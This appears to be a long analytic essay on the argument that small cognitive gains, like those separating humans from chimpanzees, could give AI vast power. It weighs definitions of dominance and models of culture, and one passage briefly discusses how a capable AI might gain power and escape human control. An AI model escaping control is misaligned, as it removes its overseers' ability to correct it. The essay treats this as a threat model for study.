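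Premise 2 of the chimpanzee-to-human argument is true on this measure. People keep chimpanzees in zoos, decide where they may live and can give them contraceptives, and chimpanzees have no comparable control over people. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys and drive some other animals away from food, but they do not breed, herd or farm anything. Ants do all three, if we count the selection of their fungi as breeding. Ants therefore outrank chimpanzees on the older and simpler forms of control, but nobody concludes from this that ants are more intelligent. An inference from control to cognition therefore has to start from flexible, planned control.

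## Whether the argument changes the meaning of dominance

Humans are far ahead of chimpanzees in mass, ecological effect, change to the planet and control over other species, so premise 2 of the chimpanzee-to-human argument is true on all four measures. But "dominance" could still mean mass in the premises and control in the conclusion, which would be equivocation.

The table compares humans with chimpanzees and with three groups that owe little or nothing of their success to intelligence.

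| Measure | Humans | Chimpanzees | Ants | Bacteria | Cattle | Do humans lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (million tonnes of carbon) | 60 | 0.0015 | 12 | 28,000 | 60 | No |
| Ecological effect | Take 19% of potential plant growth on land | Spread forest seeds | Turn soil and spread seeds | Supply nitrogen that plants need | Eat much of what humans harvest | In effect for their mass, but other life needs bacteria more |
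| Change to the planet | Are quickly adding carbon dioxide to the air | None known | Local changes to soil | Gave the air its oxygen | Emit methane as part of human farming | In speed, but not in size |
| Control over other species | Breed, move and wipe out many kinds of species | Hunt monkeys | Farm fungi and aphids, and raid other ants | Some alter their hosts' breeding | None | Yes |

The entries for ants and bacteria each cover thousands of species.

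### The argument on each measure

A simple test for equivocation is to replace "dominance" and "power" with one measure throughout the argument and see whether it still works. With total mass as the measure, the argument becomes: humans and chimpanzees differ little in brain and ancestry; humans collectively weigh vastly more; the difference in cognition explains the difference in mass; therefore, small gains in cognition can yield vast mass.

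The third step has little support, because cattle in total outweigh chimpanzees by about as much as humans do. If a defender replies that humans reached their numbers through farming, then the evidence for the value of thought is farming, which is a form of control, and the mass adds nothing to it. The conclusion is also beside the point, because worries about AI don't concern its mass.

The version of the argument about ecological effect has a more relevant conclusion, because a machine that altered the living world as much as humans have would matter a great deal. But the third step is weak here too. An outcome is evidence for a cause only if it is more likely with the cause than without it, and large ecological effects are common among organisms without brains, such as sea stars and bacteria. Success on these two measures by itself is therefore not evidence that intelligence is an advantage.

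Change to the planet gives the third step more support, because humans altered the air with engines and furnaces that took knowledge to build, whereas cyanobacteria altered it just by living. The problem is in the conclusion. If "vast power" means the ability to get what one wants, by-products such as global warming are the wrong kind of evidence. Humans have a large effect on the climate but little control over that effect. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous changes to the climate, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Buildings and farmland are better evidence because they show control, since people made them on purpose.

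A defender might settle for a conclusion about danger instead of power. Most of the extinctions people have caused were unintended, and a machine could likewise do great harm to humans without wanting to rule them. This version doesn't equivocate, because the claims about people and machines both concern side effects. The defender still needs a reason to think that side effects grow with cognition, since those of cyanobacteria were enormous. The most likely reason is that people cause most of their side effects while succeeding at something else, such as heating homes or clearing land for crops. So this version also depends on people's ability to get what they want.

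If "dominance" means control, the premise and the conclusion use the word in the same sense. The conclusion is then that something cleverer than people might be able to do to people what people can do to chimpanzees. Because ants and fungi manage simple forms of control, the argument has to mean flexible, planned control throughout. Any remaining fault must then lie in premise 1, in premise 3 or in the assumption that machines will repeat the human step.

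### What evolution selected for

AI Impacts and Paul Christiano question the gap between chimpanzees and humans for a different reason. They argue that evolution never selected for the things humans excel at. AI Impacts says it favoured the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. On this view, it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids were. The leap may look large only because we measure it by science and technology.

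In Christiano's version, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, such a leap could happen because natural selection favours whatever helps individuals reproduce in their present surroundings, not skills that will benefit distant descendants. An individual also gains little by passing on knowledge, even if the group gains a lot. Traits under steady selection tend to improve gradually, but a trait that isn't selected for can stay far below its potential for millions of years and then improve quickly once it helps individuals reproduce. Christiano thinks this happened with technology and science. He expects smoother progress in AI, because developers will select for usefulness all along and won't leave easy improvements unused.

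The size of the human lead by evolution's own standard depends on whether we compare total populations or surviving offspring per individual. The forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence "enormously increased utility" as evolution measures it. A head count supports this, since there are about 31,000 times as many humans as wild chimpanzees. But natural selection works mainly through small differences in how many offspring survive, and these differences compound. Suppose two populations start out equal, and one stays level while the other grows by 1% per generation. After about 1,040 generations, or 26,000 years at 25 years each, the second is 31,000 times as large, though its average member has left only 1% more surviving offspring than the first's. Human numbers did not grow that steadily, but the example shows how a small individual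 advantage can produce a very large difference in population.

None of this narrows the gap in control. Eradicating smallpox took abilities that chimpanzees lack, regardless of what evolution selected for. Christiano grants something close to the argument's conclusion when he says we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at designing technology, but he disputes the forecast that AI will make a similar leap.

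In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that the human case is evidence about possible minds as well as about evolution. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear power station. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change must be enough to extend a chimpanzee-like mind to many new subjects at once. AI developers might come across a similar change. He accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability. But he objects that Christiano gives a reason to set the human case aside and then treats smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

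Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims and doubts both. He gives a 50% probability to one of them, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills from one another. If each attempt to copy a skill has a 90% chance of success, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt, and at 95% it comes at the twentieth. A small gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long a skill survives, so culture could suddenly become much more useful even if evolution had favoured it all along. Ngo gives a 40% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it was of little use to them, 45% that it was mainly because selection did not directly favour it, as Christiano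 argues, and 15% that it was mainly because the skills were too complex for them to acquire.

The other claim is that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more useful. Ngo gives this a probability of only 30%. He points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Researchers also design modern systems only in outline and leave the rest to automatic training. If they cannot specify exactly which abilities they want, training may miss important ones, much as evolution did.

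Ngo says his probabilities are rough guesses, and he finds Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". His second doubt only partly answers that argument, which is about what developers select for, not how good they are at finding it. Even clumsy developers who always kept the most useful system would be selecting for usefulness, which evolution never did. The doubt is stronger when developers train a system on easily scored tasks and hope that wider abilities follow, because then they are not selecting directly for usefulness either.

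### Power as the ability to modify one's environment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to ranking species by intelligence because they think nobody has defined it well enough to place different species on one scale. They argue that power is what matters for the effects of AI, and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment". They hold that humans are powerful because of their technology, not their intelligence. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the whole planet, so they conclude that the added power must come from better knowledge and tools.

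This definition of power, read literally, covers bacteria. Cyanobacteria modified their environment more than people have, without any technology. Either bacteria are more powerful than humans or the definition needs another condition. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have control in mind, because the same passage mentions humans' ability to "control" their environment. Bacteria did not choose to fill the air with oxygen, so requiring control would exclude them. But it would also exclude one of the essay's own examples of human power, the ability to alter the climate, at least as people have used it so far. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a prominent reply to the argument from intelligence, therefore make the same shift from impact to control.

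The comparison between ancient and modern people is a stronger argument than the definition. Their brains are roughly the same, so something other than better brains produced the recent growth in human power. The comparison does not show why humans accumulated technology and chimpanzees did not. Humans may have needed better brains to start accumulating it, in which case intelligence would explain much of the human lead over chimpanzees, and technology would explain modern people's lead over their ancestors.

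Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, and their policy advice depends on this distinction. They describe the feared loss of control over AI as two steps, in which growing capability gives a system power and that power lets it escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen and try to ensure that a powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step by preventing capable systems from acquiring much power. This is possible in principle, since a prison can hold a brilliant person, though prisoners sometimes persuade others to let them out.

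### Dominance as steering

Defenders of the chimpanzee-to-human argument can repair it by defining dominance as steering the world towards chosen outcomes. By-products then no longer count, so cyanobacteria don't qualify as dominant, and "power" in the conclusion means the same as "dominance" in the premises.

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of steering in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We list the possible outcomes, rank them by the preferences of whoever is doing the steering, and find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome that person reached. The optimisation power is then:

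bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a rancher wants to get a herd into one of eight pens and ranks the pens from best to worst. If the herd ends up in the best pen, the share of pens at least as good as that one is 1/8, and the rancher scores 3 bits. The second-best pen gives a share of 2/8, or 2 bits, and the worst gives a share of 8/8, or 0 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits means that only about one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the rancher got.

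Because the scale is logarithmic, the size of a gap in power depends on whether we compare scores or target sizes. Someone who hits a one-in-a-trillion target scores about 40 bits, which is only twice the score for a one-in-a-million target, even though the target is a million times smaller. A defender who calls the human lead over chimpanzees "vast" therefore has to say which of the two they are comparing.

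The score also depends on whose preferences we use. If the cattle rank the pens in the opposite order, the outcome that scores 3 bits for the rancher scores 0 for them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they call the destination a free parameter. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, but we can't judge their skill without knowing their goals. Humanity as a whole has no agreed ranking of outcomes, so strictly speaking the measure applies to particular people, governments or companies.

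We can't solve this by inferring the preferences from the outcome alone. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that sequence, and cyanobacteria score very high if we suppose that they wanted oxygen. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that we predict events better by attributing aims than by using a simpler description, and by enough to justify the added complexity. Cyanobacteria fail this test because we can predict the oxygen from chemistry alone. Leafcutter ants may well pass, because when something blocks their trail, it is hard to predict each ant's path but easy to predict that leaves will reach the fungus. Yudkowsky does not call all such steering intelligent, since he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and leafcutters are good at only a few things.

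It is also hard to decide which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the ranch has 800 pens instead of eight, and the extra 792 are all worse. A rancher who gets the herd into the second-best pen now scores 8.6 bits instead of 2, for the same work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later forum post, avoids this by replacing the share of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default. If the herd would wander into one of the two best pens half the time anyway, because they have water, the rancher scores only 1 bit for the second-best pen, however many other pens there are.

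But this requires specifying what would happen by default. A comment on *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to that post, quotes the essay *Meaning and Agency* on the difficulty. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. To measure the friend's steering, you compare the result with a drive that takes random turns. But you actually expect the friend to get you there, so you have to set aside what you know about the friend's competence while keeping everything else you know. The essay calls this baseline "rather artificial". For humanity, we would have to imagine either an Earth without people or one where people act at random, and the two could give very different scores.

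The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to somebody, and all are equally likely by default. An action certain to produce the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of producing the best or the worst scores 0.79 bits on average, although its average value is 2, compared with 3 for the safe action. *Optimisation Measures* sets out six mathematical conditions for a better measure, including that a higher average value should always mean a higher score. It then proves that any measure meeting all six is just the average value on a different scale. Such a measure adds no information beyond the values themselves, so anyone who wants a distinct measure of steering probably has to give up one of the conditions.

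These difficulties rule out a precise figure for human dominance, and Yudkowsky accepts that we can't calculate exact scores for most real problems. But the argument doesn't need a precise figure. On any sensible view of what would have happened by default, smallpox would not have disappeared just when health workers were trying to eradicate it. No chimpanzee has done anything comparable, so premise 2 still holds after the repair.

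### Loose and careful versions

Anyone who cites the weight of people and livestock, the plants people take or the carbon dioxide they release, and concludes that a cleverer machine could rule over people, is equivocating, because this evidence shows impact rather than control. Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzee and human "environmental impact" is open to this charge as he worded it. But his examples in the same exchange include driving cars and travelling to the Moon, which people do on purpose, so he could replace "impact" with "steering" without weakening his argument.

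Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is more careful because both its premise and its conclusion are about who decides a species' fate. Depending on humans is not the same as being controlled by them, so we have to limit the comparison to what people can reliably do to gorillas when they try. With that limit, the argument does not change the meaning of dominance. In its summary of the argument, AI Impacts writes only that humans are more successful "in certain ways". That is true but doesn't specify the ways, and a reader who thinks of cities and farmland will draw a different conclusion from one who thinks of population.

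Even a careful version of the argument needs premise 3, that the difference in cognition explains the difference in dominance. One objection, in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals. Another comment describes a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The village idiot can now steer the world far more than Einstein could, without being any cleverer than before. Conversely, a brilliant machine with no way to affect anything outside itself would steer nothing. How much someone can achieve depends on their means as well as their intelligence, and people today inherit far more means than any chimpanzee does.

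Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence partly answers this objection. It requires success across many domains, which is not enough on its own because money, libraries and electricity are useful in most of them. It also requires efficiency, which helps more because it means adjusting for the resources somebody uses. But if we adjust for everything modern people inherit, their lead over chimpanzees may shrink, and nobody has calculated by how much.

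Defenders who now define dominance as steering can't also define intelligence as steering, or premise 3 would be true by definition. The premise must be about individual intelligence, and then it could be false, because humans might control other species mainly because of culture, cooperation or favourable circumstances.

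## Rival explanations of human dominance: intelligence, culture and ecology

Hardly anyone doubts that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, but researchers disagree about how much of humans' greater power comes from that difference. Some credit the knowledge that people pass on to one another, and others credit fire, weapons and domesticated species. A few think that early humans came to dominate their surroundings first and became more intelligent as a result.

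### Outwitting plants and prey

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", where a niche is an organism's way of life in its ecosystem. As the psychologist Steven Pinker explains in *The cognitive niche* (2010), their argument starts from the fact that almost all food except fruit is part of another organism's body. Animals evolve speed or armour to avoid being eaten, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences, but each new adaptation on either side takes many generations.

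Because humans reason about cause and effect, they can adapt much faster than the plants and animals they eat. A hunter who understands how deer behave can design a trap in an afternoon, while deer can evolve a defence against traps only over many generations. People can also soak, peel or cook a poisonous plant until it is safe to eat. This theory fits the measure of dominance as control, since it concerns how humans get food from organisms that resist being eaten.

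Pinker's example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in deep burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They fill it with smoke from burning termite nests, block the other entrances and put their ears to the ground to hear where the animal is. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed the animal, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it to make the knot rattle. The others dug where they heard the sound and found the armadillo at once.

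Pinker credits language and cooperation between non-relatives as well as reasoning, and argues that each makes the others more useful. A hunter who tells a friend how to find armadillos still has the knowledge, so he gives up little, and the friend may return the favor later. Pinker suggests that hominins, unlike other animals, evolved this combination because they already had grasping hands, walked upright, ate some meat and lived in groups.

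He also explains how minds suited to hunting could later do physics. People reuse their ideas about space and force for abstract subjects, as when they say a meeting went from three o'clock to four or a woman forced herself to leave. The reasoning they use for an object's location works equally well for the value of a variable. If he is right, this would help explain how a fairly small change could, as Yudkowsky argued, open many new subjects to a mind.

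Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a leading role in explaining the human mind. But it is hard to tell how much of a hunter's skill comes from his own reasoning. Pinker says that the Yanomamö had inherited some of their methods and improvised others. As evidence that hunting depends on knowledge, he cites figures showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. Hunting does depend on knowledge, but we would expect the same figures if young men learned most of it from their elders.

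### Starving among seals

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one of the places where people live. Their example is Sir John Franklin's British expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island in Arctic Canada. According to Boyd's essay *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years.

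The local Netsilik Inuit call the island's main harbour by a name that means "lots of fat". Getting that fat took a great deal of knowledge. Average monthly temperatures in winter are between −25 and −35°C. Inuit women made clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed boots with a waterproof double stitch. Families lived in snow houses with low entrance tunnels that held in the warmth, and burned seal fat in stone lamps because there was no wood. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a piece of down over its breathing hole and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He then struck with a harpoon whose head detached from the shaft but stayed attached to a line.

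Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and about two years to learn these skills, but they didn't. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him, and he and his crew survived.

Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test, because lead from tinned food may have weakened the men, and 129 people were a lot to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Boyd and colleagues have a better case in the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools and had good reason to want them, since they could not efficiently catch the fish that filled the streams. They went without the tools for about 40 years, and their population fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived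 in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, the Polar Inuit started using them at once, and their population grew.

Both cases compare people with people, which holds the brain constant, so they show that inherited knowledge is necessary but can't show that brains are unimportant. Brains do matter, because a chimpanzee could not have learned what Amundsen learned from the Netsilik.

Boyd and colleagues accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. They do not credit human success to these abilities, because animals differ greatly in cleverness without differing much in success. Chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys cannot, and monkeys do far better than opossums, but none of them lives in nearly as wide a range of habitats as humans do. They argue that humans differ sharply from other animals in how well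 they learn from one another. Hill et al. (2009), in *The emergence of human uniqueness*, add cooperation to social learning as a second basis of human success.

Boyd and colleagues mainly explain why humans can live almost anywhere on land, which is not quite the same as controlling other species. Rats and house mice, for example, have spread nearly as widely as people, largely by living off them.

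### Why copying is not enough

Boyd and colleagues point out that copying others brings a population no lasting benefit if all it does is save people the effort of working things out themselves. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published this result in 1988.

Suppose that a good hunting method yields 10 units of food and discovering it uses up 4, so people who work it out themselves gain 6. People who copy the method use up nothing. While copiers are rare, they copy people who have just tested the method, so they gain nearly 10 and have more children than the discoverers. As copiers become common, more of them copy other copiers, and some of what they learn is out of date because the game or the climate has changed. They stop spreading once their average gain has fallen to 6. Everybody then gains 6 on average, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

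Culture raises average fitness only if it helps people produce better knowledge. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it can do this. People can work things out when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can make small improvements to an inherited design, which is much easier than inventing a good one from nothing. And they can copy whoever seems most successful, combining one person's bow with another's way of attaching the sinew, without understanding why either works.

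The keel of the West Greenland kayak came about partly by accident. Hunters wanted to shoot from their kayaks, but the boats veered off course while they picked up and aimed their guns. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried attaching a half-submerged board to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger men copied him badly and were so embarrassed by their rudders that they hid them below the waterline, where the boards turned out to steady the boat. Other hunters improved the design over the next 50 years.

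### Henrich's model of gaining and losing skills

Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used mathematics to ask when such improvements will outrun the mistakes people make in copying. In his model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. He describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Two numbers fix the curve:

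- **Copying loss (a):** how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied.
- **Spread (b):** how much the learners' results differ from one another.

The change from one generation to the next is then:

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In a group of *N* people, the best person is on average *b* × ln *N* above the group's average, so learners aim that far above the previous generation's average. Their most common result falls short of this target by *a*. Because the curve has a long upper tail, their average result is 0.577*b* above their most common one. Adding *b* × ln *N*, −*a* and 0.577*b* gives the formula.

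For 200 learners, ln N is 5.298, so the bracketed term is 5.875. Skill grows if a/b is below 5.875 and declines if it is above. The table gives three examples.

| a/b | Change in skill per generation, with 200 learners | Chance that at least one of the 200 beats the person copied | Learners needed to prevent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.125b | 17% | 616 |
| 5 | +0.875b | 74% | 84 |
| 3 | +2.875b | Over 99% | 12 |

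When a/b is 7, usually nobody matches the best of the previous generation, and the skill slowly decays. When it is 5, somebody usually does better, and everyone in the next generation copies that person. Cutting copying loss by only a sixth would move a population at 7 from decline to growth. If a/b then stayed the same, the growth would continue without limit. A small gain in the ability to learn could therefore let a population accumulate enough skill to become vastly powerful.

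But a/b would probably not stay the same, because Henrich expects it to be higher for skills that are harder to learn. With 200 learners, improvement would stop once the skill became hard enough to raise a/b to about 5.9. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs 616 learners, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. Improvement can continue if better skills feed more people, or if teaching and writing reduce the copying loss.

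The model supports the chimpanzee-to-human argument by showing how a small mental difference could separate a species that accumulates skills from one that doesn't. It also weakens the argument, because a population can go from loss to growth in this way only once for a given skill. Going from 7 to 5 and going from 5 to 3 both add 2b to the change per generation, but the first step starts growth, while the second makes existing growth about three times as fast.

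### The dispute over the model

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. He argued that isolation had left too few learners to maintain the harder skills. He estimated that about 800 adults, in a population of roughly 4,000, were learning a given skill.

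Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticize the model's assumptions and its fit to the evidence. They argue that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best person available. In simulations where everybody copies a parent of the same sex, or the majority, population size does not affect skill. They add that the only objects Tasmanians are known to have given up are bone points, which took a few simple steps to make. Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make.

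They also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside some other explanation for the complexity of a society's tools or other culture. Two found the link that Henrich's model predicts. Of the six that did not, four found a link only with environmental risk, roughly the danger of running short of food.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that people need to copy the best only some of the time. If they do so a tenth of the time and copy their parents the rest of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the value that a/b must be below for skill to grow stays the same. They cite evidence that children often learn first from their parents and later from someone better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, people learn from great hunters and admired shamans.

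Their other main reply is that N means the number of people who share skills, which may be much larger than one tribe, so a census of a single group is the wrong figure to test. This is a reasonable objection to the six negative studies, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know how many people learned from one another in the past. The laboratory evidence is clearer. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, players learned to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs.

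Henrich and colleagues left the discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper. The evidence about bone points makes Tasmania a poor example of the loss of difficult skills. Whether population and toolkits are linked more generally is still open. A later paper, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, calls the link "highly debated" and notes that it may hold better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. The effect of small differences in copying doesn't depend on that dispute, because a/b matters in the formula even if every population is the same size.

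Both sides agree that changes in individual brains are a poor explanation for recent cultural change. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, a study of rock art around the world, reports no evidence that differences in brain size or inborn ability explain when and where culture changed over the past 50,000 years.

### Fire, throwing and helpful species

In *Catching Fire* (2009), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that energy from cooked food helped to support the growth of the human brain, which would make fire partly a cause of human intelligence. Heat softens meat and roots and makes their energy easier to absorb. Chimpanzees spend around six hours a day chewing, and people who cook need far less time. Fire also gives people more power than their muscles alone. A few people with torches can keep lions away from a camp at night or burn off a whole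 hillside to attract game.

Human bodies are also unusually good at throwing. Neil Roach and colleagues reported in 2013 that the human shoulder stores energy like a catapult as the arm swings back. A twelve-year-old baseball pitcher can throw at about 100 km/h, while an adult male chimpanzee, though stronger, manages about 30. People with stones or spears can attack a dangerous animal without coming within reach of its claws.

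Throwing may also have changed how people treated one another. The biologist Paul Bingham, whose paper *Human uniqueness* calls human ecological dominance unprecedented, argues that weapons thrown from a distance made it safe for a group to punish a bully or a cheat, which let people cooperate widely with others outside their close family.

The historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond attribute much of the power of some human societies to the species that lived with them. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Diamond counts 148 large plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated. People domesticated only 14, and the wild ancestors of 13 of those lived in Eurasia or North Africa. Farming with animals fed dense populations, in which smallpox and measles could circulate permanently. When Europeans crossed the Atlantic, these diseases killed a large share of the people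 they met, often before any fighting.

Diamond's account shows that equally intelligent groups can differ vastly in power. It is much less useful for comparing people with chimpanzees, because although geography may explain why Eurasians had horses and Australians didn't, it can't explain why humans domesticated animals and chimpanzees didn't.

Fire and weapons are also hard to separate from the competing explanations. Boyd and colleagues list fire, cooking and weapons among the products of culture, and Pinker counts cooking as part of human know-how. Hands and shoulders are more independent, since grasping hands evolved in tree-dwelling animals, but their usefulness depends on what their owner knows how to do with them.

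### Dominance before intelligence

The biologist Richard Alexander reversed the usual order of cause and effect by proposing that human ancestors gained "ecological dominance" before they became highly intelligent. He used the term to mean that predators, hunger and weather had become less important to survival and reproduction than competition with other humans. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, developed the theory into an explanation of why humans became so intelligent.

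According to David Geary's summary of the idea, quoted in Newswise's *Human brains evolved for social competition*, as human ancestors gained control of other species through hunting and other means, their main obstacle became other people with competing interests. They then needed to form alliances, guess what rivals were planning and win over the undecided. Cleverer people did better at this, but their rivals' descendants grew cleverer too. A contest with other people can keep rewarding extra intelligence, whereas a contest with plants may stop doing so, because a plant's poison does not quickly become more complicated each time a human learns to remove it. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, a later extension of Alexander's theory, adds that people's choices of partners can speed up the process, because a trait and the preference for it can reinforce each other.

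Supporters disagree about when ecological dominance began. Alexander thought that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was already dominant. *Ecological Dominance and the Final Sprint in Hominid Evolution* disputes this but adapts the rest of the theory. The date matters because if the human and chimpanzee lines both inherited dominance, it can't by itself explain why only one of them changed so much. CARTA's *Ecological Dominance*, an entry in an encyclopedia of human origins, links the idea to *Homo erectus*, which lived long after the two lines split.

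Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) tested several theories of brain growth with a mathematical model, in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. Each individual in the model divides its energy at every age between growing a brain, growing a body and reproducing. A bigger brain uses more energy but gives the individual skills for obtaining it. The researchers varied the challenges those skills helped with: getting food alone, getting it with others, competing with other individuals, and competing as a group against other groups. They then calculated which brain and body sizes would evolve.

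Brains and bodies of human size evolved when 60% of the challenges were individual struggles with the environment, 30% were cooperative struggles with the environment and 10% were contests between groups. Competition between individuals did not help produce them. Cooperation tended to reduce brain size, because individuals can save energy by relying on their partners' skills. These results count against Alexander and Flinn's theory that competition between people was the main cause of large human brains.

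The result isn't decisive, because it depends on how the model represents competition. The social challenges in the model concern obtaining energy, so the model may miss rivalry over mates and status. González-Forero and Gardner also found that getting food would favour such large brains only if people could keep learning useful skills into adulthood, and they suggested that culture made this possible. In a 2024 extension, González-Forero found that large brains could evolve without direct selection for brain size, as a side effect of selection on fertility. This again required a difficult environment and, apparently, cumulative culture.

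If Alexander and Flinn are right, premise 3 of the chimpanzee-to-human argument partly reverses cause and effect, since much of human intelligence would be a result of dominance. But this early dominance was modest. Hominins had less to fear from leopards, but they did not yet breed cattle or eradicate diseases. The intelligence that evolved later could still explain why their descendants do.

### What "mainly cognitive" can mean

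All these explanations give some role to intelligence and some to other causes. Becoming Human's *Human uniqueness* attributes the unusual features of humans to cognition, culture and cooperation, and adds that these evolved together. When causes work together, it is difficult to determine how much each contributed, even with perfect information.

Suppose that a species' power equals its individual intelligence multiplied by its accumulated knowledge. If chimpanzees score 1 on both, and humans score 3 for intelligence and 1,000 for knowledge, then humans are 3,000 times as powerful. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the problem.

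One method of dividing the credit uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 3, the factor for intelligence, is about 14% of the logarithm of 3,000, the combined factor, so intelligence gets 14% of the credit and knowledge gets 86%. Another method is to remove one cause at a time and see how much of the human lead disappears. If people had the intelligence of chimpanzees but kept all their knowledge, their power would fall from 3,000 to 1,000, and they would lose two-thirds of their lead. If they kept their intelligence but lost their knowledge, they would lose 99.9% of their lead. These shares add up to far more than 100% because most of the lead depends on both causes.

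A compromise is to introduce the causes one at a time, in both possible orders, and average each cause's contribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this method for dividing the gains from cooperation. Intelligence adds 2 if it comes first and 2,000 if it comes second.

| Method | Share due to intelligence | Share due to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 14% | 86% |
| Average over both orders | 33% | 67% |
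| Loss if that cause alone is removed | 67% | 99.9% |

Even the third method overstates the contribution of knowledge, because it assumes that people with the minds of chimpanzees could keep human knowledge, when they could not read the books or repair the machines. If removing the cognitive difference also removes the knowledge that depends on it, the whole human lead disappears, and dominance is 100% cognitive. But by the same reasoning, dominance is also 100% due to anything else it required, which may include hands.

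The first method also depends on the scale. If we measured intelligence differently and humans scored 30 instead of 3, with knowledge at 100, total power would be the same but intelligence would get 42% of the credit. Nobody has a scale on which "three times as intelligent" has a definite meaning across species. Yudkowsky's idea of dividing credit among causes works only after someone has chosen a method and a scale.

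A difference is easier to explain when brains stay the same, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of modern people with their distant ancestors. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both brains and knowledge, and no natural comparison completely separates the effects of the two.

Further gains in intelligence could still be important even if intelligence accounts for only a small share of human power. In the example, raising intelligence by 1 point adds only 1 unit of power to a species with no accumulated knowledge, but adds 1,000 to humans. Someone who credits culture with most of human power can therefore still expect a more intelligent mind with access to that culture to be very powerful. However, the example assumes that intelligence multiplies power in this way, and the actual relationship may be different. If power grew with the square root of intelligence, for example, doubling intelligence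 would increase power by only 41%.

### Whether the capacity for culture is cognitive

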